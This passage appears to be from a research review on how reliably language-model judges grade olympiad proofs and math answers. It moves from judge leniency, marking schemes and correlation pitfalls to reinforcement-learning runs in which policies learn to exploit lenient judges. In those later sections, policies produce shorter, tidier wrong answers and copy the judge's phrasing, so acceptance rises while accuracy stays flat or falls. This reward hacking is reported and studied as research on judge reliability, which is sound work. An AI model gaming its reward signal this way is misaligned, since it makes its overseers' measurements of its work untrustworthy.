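Mahdavi and colleagues then gave the grader a similar reference solution, but this barely changed its average error on the MathArena set, from 2.32 points to 2.27. They also tried a longer procedure in which the model broke the reference solution into its main ideas, divided the seven points among them, and then graded the attempt. Different versions of this procedure reduced the average error to between 1.26 and 1.50 points. Apparently, the grader had mostly lacked a rule for how much each piece of progress is worth.

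### What reference material changes

Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with more judges in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*. Their dataset, ProofBench, has 435 proofs by three models for 145 problems from six competitions. Five experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7 using a marking scheme for each problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. Two or more experts graded 41% of the proofs, and their grades were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time.

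Ma and colleagues tested six judges with and without a reference solution and the marking scheme. The table gives each judge's average error in points, where a positive number means the judge was too generous.

| Judge | Neither | Reference only | Marking scheme only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | +0.48 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | +0.80 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +1.29 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
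| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.95 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +2.45 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.89 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six judges were too generous when they had no reference material, and giving them the marking scheme corrected most of this. Giving them the reference solution as well made every judge more generous again, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This was an improvement for o3, which had been slightly too strict with the marking scheme alone, but not for the four weaker judges.

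These averages combine different results for weak and strong proofs. Without any material, o3 over-scored weak proofs (human grades of 0 to 2) by 1.7 points on average. It gave strong proofs (human grades of 5 to 7) 0.8 points less than it did with the material. The missing material therefore narrowed the difference between weak and strong proofs by about 2.5 points. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would restore a difference that had only shrunk, but it would also magnify the grader's random errors.

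These results probably overstate how well judges with a marking scheme grade, because the human experts had used the same scheme. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme, its grades agreed less well with the human ones. A developer who trains on new problems has to generate new schemes and has no human grades to compare them with.

In the yes-or-no tests, by contrast, showing judges the official solution made little difference. Dekoninck and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 0.3 points for GPT-5 and rose by 2.8 for o3. A judge can often find a fatal error without seeing the intended solution, but deciding whether an unfinished argument deserves 1 point or 3 requires knowing how much is left to prove.

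### Planted errors and the newest judges

The most recent test is less reassuring about marking schemes. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) made 48 proofs from the official solutions to the six USAMO problems of 2025. They chose a target grade for each proof and planted errors by hand so that it should lose the right number of points. The errors included logical gaps, theorems applied where they don't hold, and slips in calculation. A few proofs were left intact. Two experts then graded the proofs, giving the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time.

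Ospanov and colleagues tested 20 judges, counting versions of a model with and without extended reasoning as separate judges. The newest came from DeepSeek's V4 series of April 2026, and more capable models have appeared since. When the judges had a reference solution and a marking scheme, 18 of the 20 were too generous. Without either, 11 of the 14 judges tested were too strict. The table gives the average error in points for some of the judges.

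| Judge | With reference and marking scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reasoning | −0.62 | −1.41 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no reasoning | +2.06 | −2.51 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | +0.26 | −0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | +2.07 | −2.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.37 | +1.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +1.94 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.90 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5 | +0.96 | −0.60 |
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.80 |

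Ma and colleagues found nearly the reverse. In their test, GPT-5 was too generous by 1.03 points without material and by 0.30 points with it, but on the planted errors it was too strict by 0.60 points without material and too generous by 0.96 points with it.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the proofs were produced. A proof with planted errors keeps the structure and most of the wording of the official solution, so a judge working through the marking scheme finds something resembling each item. Ospanov and colleagues observe that the scheme leads small judges to award most of the points on each line. Ma and colleagues noticed the same weakness in their own best grader, which gave too much credit to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claims were false.

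How lenient a judge looks also depends on the quality of the proofs, because a judge that gives middling grades when it is unsure will look lenient on bad proofs and strict on good ones. Proofs with planted errors are mostly sound, and their human grades average roughly 4 points, while the averages in ProofBench range from 1.26 to 3.09 points, depending on the competition.

Neither set can show for certain how a judge will treat a particular policy's proofs. ProofBench is larger and consists of proofs written by models, so it is the better guide to the start of training. But a policy that learns what a marking scheme rewards may start writing proofs like the planted ones, which include every expected step but make one of them false. On the planted proofs, most of the newer judges were about as lenient as the older judges were on ordinary proofs when given no help.

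Extended reasoning reduced the problem considerably, cutting DeepSeek-V3.2's error from 2.07 points to 0.26 when it had the reference material. Even so, no judge agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. The standard measure used here, quadratic weighted kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it penalises large differences most. The experts scored 0.76, compared with 0.69 for the best judge with the reference material and 0.53 for the best without it.

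Leniency also depends on the combination of model and prompt. ProofGrader, the best grader from Ma and colleagues' study, gives o3 both kinds of material and takes the median of five grades. Its average error on ProofBench was close to zero. When Ospanov and colleagues reused its prompt with other models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was too strict by 0.71 points and Kimi K2.5 was too generous by 2.21. Anyone who replaces the model behind a grader therefore has to measure the grader's leniency again.

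### Judges that grade their own proofs

In self-rewarding training, the policy and the judge come from the same model, so it matters how well models judge their own work. Dekoninck and colleagues examined four models, and all except a Qwen model were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. For example, o3 was 76.9% accurate on its own proofs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 79.4% accurate on its own.

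Ma and colleagues' grades show whether the judges scored too high or too low. With both kinds of reference material, Gemini over-scored its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points, compared with 0.45 for DeepSeek-R1's proofs and almost nothing for o3's. DeepSeek-R1 over-scored its own proofs by 0.99 points and Gemini's by nearly as much, while o3 under-scored its own by 0.37. Models thus have particular trouble with their own mistakes, but this does not always make them lenient.

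The finding also affects how to interpret the test of Gemini 2.5 Pro on shortlist problems, because Gemini wrote all the solutions in that test. But Gemini was also too generous to the MathArena solutions, which came from many models.

### Asking the same judge several times

Developers often run a judge several times and combine the results, which helps a little. Taking the majority of five verdicts raised GPT-5's accuracy on the Open Proof Corpus by 1.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 4.4. Averaging five of o3's grades on ProofBench reduced the typical size of its errors (the root mean square) from about 1.27 points to 1.17, but left the average error unchanged at 0.02 points.

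Repeated grading removes only errors that vary from run to run. If a judge misses a certain kind of gap every time, a majority vote misses it too. GPT-4o gave almost identical grades in all of Ospanov and colleagues' repeated runs, and it remained about 3 points too generous however they combined the grades. Mahdavi and colleagues found that averaging did not consistently improve most of their procedures. Repetition mainly reduces random errors, which are less serious because they mostly slow training down, whereas systematic errors can derail it.

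Ospanov and colleagues' MABGrader instead uses the extra runs to have a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 in turn, then rate how fair the proposed grades are, with most of the ratings going to the plausible ones. With 16 rounds, this reduced Gemini 3 Pro Preview's excess from 1.38 points to 0.34 and Kimi K2.5's from 2.15 to 0.20. Qwen3.5-27B went from 1.81 points too generous to 0.98 points too strict, so the method doesn't reliably remove the bias. It also requires a reference solution and a marking scheme.

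### Sound proofs that lose points

Judges can also be too harsh. Ma and colleagues inspected 50 proofs on which ProofGrader's runs had differed from the human grade by at least two points, and found that under-crediting was about as common as over-crediting (12.2% and 10.8%). Some of the under-credited proofs were correct but contained an early misstep. In others, the grader deducted points twice for the same flaw or penalized the proof for not justifying details that a mathematician would consider obvious. The over-credited proofs often used an impressive technique to support a false claim, or contained a fatal error, such as an invalid reduction to a simpler case, that the grader scored as a minor omission.

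Together, these two faults favour polished proofs. Suppose a policy writes two proofs for the same problem. The first recovers from a false start and ends correctly, but the grader gives it 5 points instead of 7. The second reads smoothly but relies on a false lemma, and the grader gives it 6 points instead of 2. The flawed proof then gets the higher advantage, although neither grading error is unusually large and they average only one point of leniency.

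Stricter instructions shift the balance between these faults but don't necessarily make a grader more accurate. Ma and colleagues told some judges to follow the marking scheme exactly and penalise any departure from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's grades went from 0.63 points too high to 0.32, and its overall error fell. o3 had shown no bias, but the same instructions made its grades 0.30 points too low and less accurate overall. Following the scheme literally is also unfair to correct proofs that take a different approach from the one in the scheme.

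### Judges that check final answers

Judges are far more reliable when they only have to compare a final answer with a known correct one. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, built such a judge from Gemini 2.5 Pro for a set of 400 olympiad problems with short answers. The judge finds the final answer in a solution and decides whether it is equivalent to the reference. On 800 solutions by Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, its verdicts compared with those of human experts as follows:

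| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 517 | 8 |
| Wrong answers | 1 | 274 |

This gives a TPR of 98.5% and an FPR of 0.4%. The FPR estimate is rough because it is based on only one wrongly accepted answer, and the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. Still, no proof grader comes close to these rates.

Not all judges grade answers well, even with a reference answer. *VerifyBench* (2025), a benchmark for such judges, found considerable room for improvement, especially among smaller models. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many judges accepted answers with no mathematical content. Collections of ordinary solutions contain few such answers, so a judge that does well on these collections may still have this fault.

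A low error rate on final answers also doesn't show that the reasoning behind them is valid. Dekoninck and colleagues checked how many solutions with correct final answers also contained a valid proof. Counting only those that did reduced accuracy by 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and by almost 30% for o3.

### How a high correlation can hide leniency

Researchers often summarise a grader's quality by the correlation between its grades and human ones. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together and ignores any constant difference between them, as Mahdavi and colleagues point out. Suppose people give four proofs 0, 1, 3 and 5 points out of 7, and a grader adds two points to each, giving 2, 3, 5 and 7. The correlation is a perfect 1, even though the worthless proof earns 2 points and an incomplete one gets full marks.

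This uniform excess would do no harm in GRPO. But if the developers turned the judge's grades into a yes-or-no reward with a pass mark of 5, the policy would also be rewarded for the 3-point proof.

Correlation can also stay high when leniency is uneven, and uneven leniency does affect GRPO. For example, a grader might mark ten proofs, five worth 0 points and five worth 7, and make only one mistake, giving 7 to a worthless proof. It has then given full marks to a fifth of the worthless proofs, yet its correlation with the human grades is 0.82. That is higher than the correlation of any grader in Mahdavi and colleagues' individual tests, or of any judge on Ospanov and colleagues' human-graded proofs.

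GPT-4o graded a larger set of proofs in which a language model had planted the errors. It gave 3.37 points too many on average and matched the intended grade only 0.5% of the time. Its grades still had a correlation of 0.53 with the intended ones, which on its own would suggest a mediocre but usable grader. The intended grades came from the procedure that created the proofs, not from people. When experts checked 50 of the proofs, their grades differed from the intended ones by 0.77 points on average, but the differences went in both directions, so the net bias was only about 0.1 points.

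The best-known correlations between automatic and human grades for proofs come from IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems that Luong and colleagues published with an automatic grader. The grader gives Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. Across 14 models, the correlation was 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones.

These figures measure how well the grader ranks models, which is easier than grading single proofs. On the basic problems, human graders gave the models between 12% and 89% of the available points, a wide spread that makes ranking easier. Errors on single proofs largely cancel out in each model's average, and raising every grade by the same amount doesn't affect the correlation. Luong and colleagues describe their grader as a reasonable proxy and based their main results on human grades. When Ospanov and colleagues used that grader's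 prompt with the newer Gemini 3 Pro Preview to grade their proofs with planted errors, the grades were 1.49 points too high on average.

GRPO needs a grader to rank several attempts at the same problem correctly. Ma and colleagues measured this with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. o3 scored 0.50 with all the reference material and 0.44 without it. If no grades were tied, 0.50 would mean that o3 put three out of four pairs of proofs in the right order. This test may be too easy, because the three proofs for each problem came from different models, and attempts by a single policy are likely to be more alike.

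The average error can also be misleading, because grades that are too high cancel out grades that are too low. On the planted errors, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reference material had an average error of only −0.03 points, but its grades differed from the human ones by 1.9 points on average. To know what a grader will reward, a developer has to look at its errors on bad and good proofs separately.

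### When correct solutions are rare

Test sets usually contain a fair number of correct solutions, but training on hard problems often produces very few. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 proofs are correct, and that the judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. It then accepts 45 correct proofs and 95 wrong ones, so 68% of the proofs it rewards are wrong. If 36% of the proofs were correct, as in Dekoninck and colleagues' test, the judge's accuracy would still be 90%, but only about 16% of the proofs it accepted would be wrong.

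To keep wrong proofs to a tenth of those it accepts in the harder setting, the judge can accept only 5 of the 950 wrong proofs, an FPR of about 0.5%. The judge of final answers might meet this standard, but current tests are too small to show whether any proof judge does. The test set of the Open Proof Corpus has about 187 wrong proofs, so accepting just one gives a measured FPR of 0.5%. A judge that accepted none of them could still have a true FPR of 1.5%.

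### When solutions are selected to please the judge

In a fixed test, the solutions are written in advance and are not selected for how highly the judge rates them. Best-of-$n$ selection is a small step towards training conditions, because it picks the solutions the judge rates highest. Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems and used different graders to choose one proof per problem. Human experts gave the proofs chosen by ProofGrader an average of 4.14 points, not far below the 4.62 points that choosing the best proof every time would have achieved. The proofs chosen by a yes-or-no judge, also based on o3, averaged only 2.48 points, partly because it could not rank the proofs it accepted.

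Dekoninck and colleagues ran a similar experiment in which o4-mini both wrote and judged the proofs, without reference material. Selecting proofs by its verdicts or grades raised the share of correct ones from 26% to 36%, but going beyond about five candidates brought no further improvement. Having the judge compare proofs in pairs raised the share to 47%. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, however, ProofGrader did better than pairwise comparison, probably because it had a marking scheme, which makes grades given to individual proofs much more informative.

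Choosing the best of 16 proofs still applies very little selection pressure compared with a training run that scores millions of solutions. The model that writes the proofs also stays the same, so only errors it already makes can fool the judge.

A fixed test may contain no examples of an error that later spreads during training. Suppose that one in 500 of a policy's wrong proofs uses an invalid argument that the judge always accepts. A test set with 187 wrong proofs then has a 69% chance of containing no example of it, and the error adds only 0.2 percentage points to the judge's true FPR. Some errors this rare disappear before a policy learns to exploit them, as Egashira and colleagues found with their artificial faults. To learn which ones survive, researchers have to train a policy against the judge and check its solutions with labels produced without the judge.

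## Training against judges that see no reference answer

To find out which of a judge's errors persist through training, researchers train a model on problems with known answers and hide those answers from the judge. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, while a program separately checks each final answer against the known one to produce a gold label. The researchers can then compare true accuracy with the judge's acceptance rate during training and see whether a rising reward reflects better mathematics.

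If accuracy stays flat during training, the judge may not be at fault, because the policy might not have improved with perfect rewards either. Careful studies therefore repeat the run with the gold label as the reward. Some also try random rewards, because random rewards alone have improved some Qwen models.

The method needs problems with checkable final answers, so these experiments are a proxy for tasks where developers need a judge, such as proofs. They also measure whether the answer is right, but not whether the reasoning is valid.

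### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers, and Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. In the main experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model was both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 questions and then scored them. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question and trained the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the other less likely. Like GRPO, DPO learns by comparing attempts at the same problem.

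Zhou ran the experiment three times and tested the resulting models on 1,319 new problems. On average, the judge's acceptance rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8% while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%, leaving the 73.5-point judge–truth gap mentioned earlier.

About 51 points of that gap existed before training. The untrained model accepted 65% of its own wrong answers, and training raised this to 91%. An audit of the first batch of answers would have revealed most of the leniency that the policy exploited.

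Because the policy and the judge were the same model, training could have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou ruled this out on a sample of 128 problems by having the original model score wrong answers from before and after training. Its false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89%, so the answers had become more convincing. The rate rose from 44% to 93% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 60% to 89% for one with 14 billion. The wrong answers that passed after training were shorter on average than those that had passed before. They were cleanly laid out but contained arithmetic mistakes.

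In the control run, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the known answer and kept the rest of the procedure the same. The judge–truth gap moved by less than 1 point and accuracy rose by 3 points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, acceptance rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore comes from the judge's reward, not from DPO. But even perfect rewards added only 3 points of accuracy in this short procedure, so the growth of the gap is stronger evidence against the judge than the flat accuracy.

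Other models gave weaker or less consistent results. With Google's Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. The five runs differed only in their random choices, so whether a policy learns to exploit the judge in a short run depends partly on chance. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy grew less.

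### Whether the errors fool other judges

A policy might learn tricks that work only on the judge that trained it, in which case a developer could catch them with a second judge. Zhou tested whether this happens by having four other models score the 4-billion-parameter policy's answers from before and after training. The table gives each judge's FPR and $J$ (TPR minus FPR) for one of the three runs.

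| Judge | FPR before | FPR after | $J$ before | $J$ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the policy itself) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |

All four judges became more lenient towards the new answers, although none had been used in the training. Llama's FPR rose the least, by 9 points. This explains only part of the fall in its $J$. The rest came from a drop of about 10 points in the share of correct answers it accepted.

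Training a Qwen policy against a Llama judge also left a gap of about 40 points, so using a judge from another family reduces the problem but does not remove it. Zhou found that ensembles of judges remained exploitable.

### What changes when the policy can reason

The main result comes from an artificial setting. Zhou switched off the policy's extended reasoning and told it to return only a short structured answer. When allowed to reason, the same model solves about 93% of these problems. The judge was also limited to 256 tokens for its assessment, and its instructions listed the score before the explanation, so a judge that followed this order scored the answer before writing any argument.

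Zhou suppressed reasoning to make the policy usually wrong without changing the problems. This imitates a model working at the limit of its ability. The imitation may be imperfect, because a capable model that answers too hastily may make different errors from one that cannot solve the problem. A judge could also catch slips in simple arithmetic by doing the calculation.

When the policies could reason at length, they were right 76% to 88% of the time before training, and the final gaps were only 8.6 to 12.5 points. In a single run on a variant of GSM8K, the 4-billion-parameter policy started at 83.6% accuracy and ended with a gap of 8.6 points. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, so the gap was small only because the policy gave few of them.

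Zhou also found some evidence of leniency on harder problems, with normal reasoning but no training. Mistral's Ministral-3-8B wrote 16 solutions to each of 30 AIME problems and judged them itself. When Zhou picked solutions by these verdicts, the judge's acceptance rate for them exceeded their accuracy by 34.8 percentage points. About a third of all the solutions had no readable final answer, so the exact size of this gap is uncertain. The gap remained positive for single, unselected solutions even when Zhou counted every unreadable or cut-off one as rejected. Reference-free judges can therefore be lenient without any artificial handicap on the policy, but the rise to 94% acceptance at 20% accuracy has been shown only with the handicap.

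### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Zhou's main experiment can't separate the effect of the judge's ability from that of the policy's, because the same model served as both. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, varied them separately by training two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, in 12 combinations. The judges stayed frozen while the policies trained.

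Training used GRPO on GSM8K for 150 to 250 steps, with 8 problems and 8 solutions per problem at each step and no penalty for drifting from the initial model. Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The reward was the judge's probability of answering yes, adjusted to match how often solutions with similar probabilities had been correct before training. To compute acceptance rates, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start of training.

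Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic, wrote the code, ran all computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. Wang designed the stages of the study, checked the numbers and read the sampled answers. He fixed a written plan before each stage, but chose some of his measures after seeing earlier results. The paper discloses these changes in detail, so readers can more easily tell planned tests from later ones.

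The table shows all 12 pairings, with two to four runs each. AUC is the probability that the judge scores a random correct solution above a random wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. Accuracy is measured on 200 held-out problems, and the last column gives the FPR on the policy's training solutions.

| Policy | Judge | AUC at start | Accuracy: start → step 150 | FPR: start → steps 101–150 |
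|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.02 | 43% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 45% → 99% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 45% → 91% |
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 7B | 0.83 | 0.33 → 0.21 | 27% → 89% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.25 | 27% → 86% |
| 0.5B | Llama-3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 28% → 76% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 16% → 47% |
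| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.61 → 0.43 | 56% → 98% |
| 1.5B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.44 | 54% → 91% |
| 1.5B | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.47 | 55% → 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 0.61 → 0.59 | 36% → 78% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 0.61 → 0.61 | 22% → 54% |

No pairing raised mean accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point in training. The worst result came from training the 0.5B policy against the smallest of its judges, a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. The policy's accuracy fell from 0.33 to 0.02, while the share of the same held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.62 to 1.00.

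With gold labels as the reward, the 1.5B policy gained 0.054 on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 0.013 to 0.096). The 0.5B policy gained 0.022, with an interval that includes zero. The smaller policy's lack of improvement therefore can't be attributed to the judges, but the larger policy's probably can, though the margin is small. The best mean gain under any judge was 0.037, on a test where chance alone typically moves the result by about 0.035.

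The drops in accuracy are more convincing than the missing gains. Under gold labels, the 0.5B policy's accuracy was still 0.32 after 150 steps, but training with three of the judges reduced it to 0.11 or below. Random judging errors should only have slowed learning, since $J$ was positive in every pairing at the start (between about 0.25 and 0.64 at Wang's thresholds). The policy must have been able to learn to trigger the judges' errors.

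### What the accepted errors look like

In one problem from the dataset, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the task is to find the total. After 57 steps of training against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the strongest in the experiment, the 1.5B policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28. It then ended a tidy solution with 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. The correct sum is 41, but the judge gave the solution a score of 0.82 and accepted it.

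An AI agent classified the first error in 220 solutions that the judge had accepted but the program had marked wrong. In 127 the plan was wrong, such as a missing step or a wrong operation. Another 54 had an arithmetic slip, and 28 misread a quantity in the problem. The policies had not learned to get wrong answers accepted by adding strange symbols or special phrases, and in nearly all pairings the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected. A developer who skimmed the solutions for signs of cheating would probably have noticed nothing.

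Some policies did pick up a feature of their judge's style. Under the 3-billion-parameter Llama judge, they stopped marking the final answer with the symbols they had learned and began to write "The answer is", a phrase common in Llama's own output. In one run, the judge accepted 95% of wrong answers in the new format, compared with 81% in the old one. Wang's program at first counted correct answers in a new format as wrong, so he switched to a less strict one. In a check of 300 answers that the judges had accepted but the new program had marked wrong, 17 were correct, 12 of them from the pairing of the 1.5B policy with the 7B Qwen judge. That judge's true FPR is therefore somewhat lower than the table shows.

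The errors transferred less well than Zhou's. Wang had the 3-billion-parameter Llama model score wrong answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen2.5 judge, and it was hardly more lenient towards them than towards ordinary wrong answers. Errors that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges transferred partly. Perhaps a weak judge rewards errors that only it misses, while a stronger judge rewards only errors that most models find hard to detect.

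### Accuracy that rises without new ability

The solutions that Wang's policies wrote during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case rising from 23% to 47% correct, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the policies learned to solve new problems. A policy picks its words partly at random during training, so it makes some mistakes that it wouldn't make if it always chose the most probable next word. Training can remove these mistakes just by making the policy less random, an effect Wang calls sampling sharpening.

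After 50 steps, he tested the policies from four of the rising pairings in two ways, by sampling at random and by always choosing the most probable word. The 1.5B policy trained against the 3B Qwen judge had gained 23 points with random sampling but only 3.5 with the most probable word, which is within the margin of error. The other three showed the same pattern, and so did the runs with gold labels. So early in training, even a judge that is being exploited can raise the accuracy of sampled answers. The FPR was usually rising by then too, and in 33 of the 42 runs the judge was substantially fooled before sampled accuracy peaked.

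### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang mainly wanted to find out what determines how badly a policy exploits its judge. One view, which he draws partly from work at Google DeepMind on judges weaker than their policies, is that it depends on the difference in capability between judge and policy. If so, developers need ever stronger judges as their policies improve. The other view is that it depends on the judge's own quality, so a good judge stays useful even as the policy catches up.

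To measure the damage, Wang calculated how much of the judge's remaining resistance the policy had worn down:

$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}$$

$\text{FPR}_0$ is the false positive rate at the start, so $h$ is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. A rise from 16% to 47% gives $h$ = 0.31 / 0.84, or about 0.37. He recorded the average of $h$ in steps 101 to 150 to measure the size of the rise, and the step at which $h$ first stayed above a threshold to measure its speed.

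The most direct test compares two pairings chosen in advance. The capability gap between the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge is larger, in both size and skill, than the gap between the 1.5B policy and the 7B Qwen judge. If the gap were decisive, the 3B judge should have taken at least as long to fool. Instead, its policy fooled it about 3.5 times sooner at the main threshold, and to a greater extent. A second pair differed in the same direction.

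Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC were fooled less deeply, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between AUC and depth (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the capability gap and depth was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each family, the larger judge was also fooled less deeply. But judges of similar size differed widely between families. Among those with 7 to 8 billion parameters, $h$ levelled off at 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo.

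This still doesn't settle the question, mainly because the two explanations make nearly the same predictions. Wang defines the capability gap as the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, both on a logarithmic scale. For a given policy, accuracy is constant, so ranking the judges by gap gives the same order as ranking them by quality. Only comparisons between policies can distinguish the explanations, and there were only two, with seven judge pairings for one and five for the other. The difference between the two correlations was −0.38, with an interval from −0.95 to 0.00. That interval is too narrow, because the calculation treats the pairings as independent although they share policies and judges.

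The experiment also provides little evidence about judges weaker than the policy, where the gap might matter most. The one judge smaller than its policy, Qwen3-0.6B, solved the problems about as well as the policy and came from a different model family. The judge it was compared with accepted 98% of wrong answers, so there was almost no room for a worse result.

AUC may still be a useful warning before training. Wang set his predictions before training the 0.5B policy against three further judges, which are included in the table. AUC correctly ranked the judges by how much the policy would fool them, while a more elaborate predictor misordered one pair. However, a random guess would order three judges correctly one time in six.

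### Runs in which a judge improved the policy

Other studies have successfully trained policies with judges that see no reference answer. The most extensive is by Aggarwal and colleagues, who call their method RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. They trained a Qwen3-1.7B policy on 3,000 competition-style problems whose answers a rule-based program can't reliably check, then tested it on five mathematics competitions with numerical answers. They changed the judge between runs and kept the policy and the problems the same.

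| Source of the reward | Average accuracy on five competitions |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2% |
| Best of three reward models that give a score without reasoning | 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, the same model as the policy | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained as a judge | 43.4% |

The language-model judges in this experiment wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. To train the best judge, Aggarwal and colleagues collected about 19,000 of the policy's solutions, had GPT-OSS-120B label them as correct or incorrect, and rewarded the judge for matching the labels. This judge needed no reference answers during the policy's training, but it had already learned from labelled solutions.

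No run used random rewards, but comparing the judges provides a similar control. If any reward had been enough to improve this policy, training with the Llama judge should have improved it too, but it did not. One of the reward models without reasoning lowered accuracy to 29.8%.

The benefit of training the judge is less certain than the benefit of using a large one. Most of the trained judge's 1.5-point advantage over the untrained Qwen3-32B comes from one competition, where policies scored 33.3% with the trained judge and 26.7% with the untrained one. On the other four competitions, they averaged 45.9% and 45.7%. Training the judge on other models' solutions instead of the policy's gave 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly worse than not training it. A judge that gets better at grading one model's errors may therefore not get better at grading another's, which fits the finding that leniency depends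 on which wrong solutions a judge grades.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* adds the controls that RLLM lacks. Its policy was also Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on competition problems from the MATH dataset. The 26-billion-parameter judge gave a probability that the final answer was correct, without writing any reasoning. The developers adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled solutions from other models, then froze the judge. On a standard test of 500 MATH problems, accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%. Training with the answer key gave 76.9%, and random rewards added only 0.65 points. The gap between the judge's rewards and true accuracy stayed stable during training. The company that ran the study also built the judge, so an independent replication would be valuable.

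Both studies show that training against judges that see no reference answer can improve a model's mathematics. On problems with easily checked answers, Aggarwal and colleagues' trained judge did slightly better without the answers (41.2%) than a rule-based checker did with them (39.6%).

### Why the results differ

The table compares one run from each study with a run that trained the same policy using known answers. The figures for Aggarwal and colleagues are for the easily checked problems, where the rule-based program gives a fair comparison.

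| Study | Judge | Solutions judged in training | Gain from the judge | Gain from known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Qwen3-4B, judging itself | about 1,000 | −0.7 points | +3 |
| Wang, 1.5B policy | Qwen2.5-7B | 9,600 by step 150 | 0 | +5.4 |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | 26B, calibrated | 25,600 | +4.6 | +4.7 |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | Qwen3-32B, trained | up to 256,000 | +6.0 | +4.4 |

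Judge strength is the most plausible explanation. The successful judges had at least 26 billion parameters and had been prepared with labelled solutions, while Wang's had at most 8 billion and were used as released. Results within each study also fit this explanation. In Wang's experiment, better judges did less harm, and in Aggarwal and colleagues', the larger Qwen judge produced a better policy.

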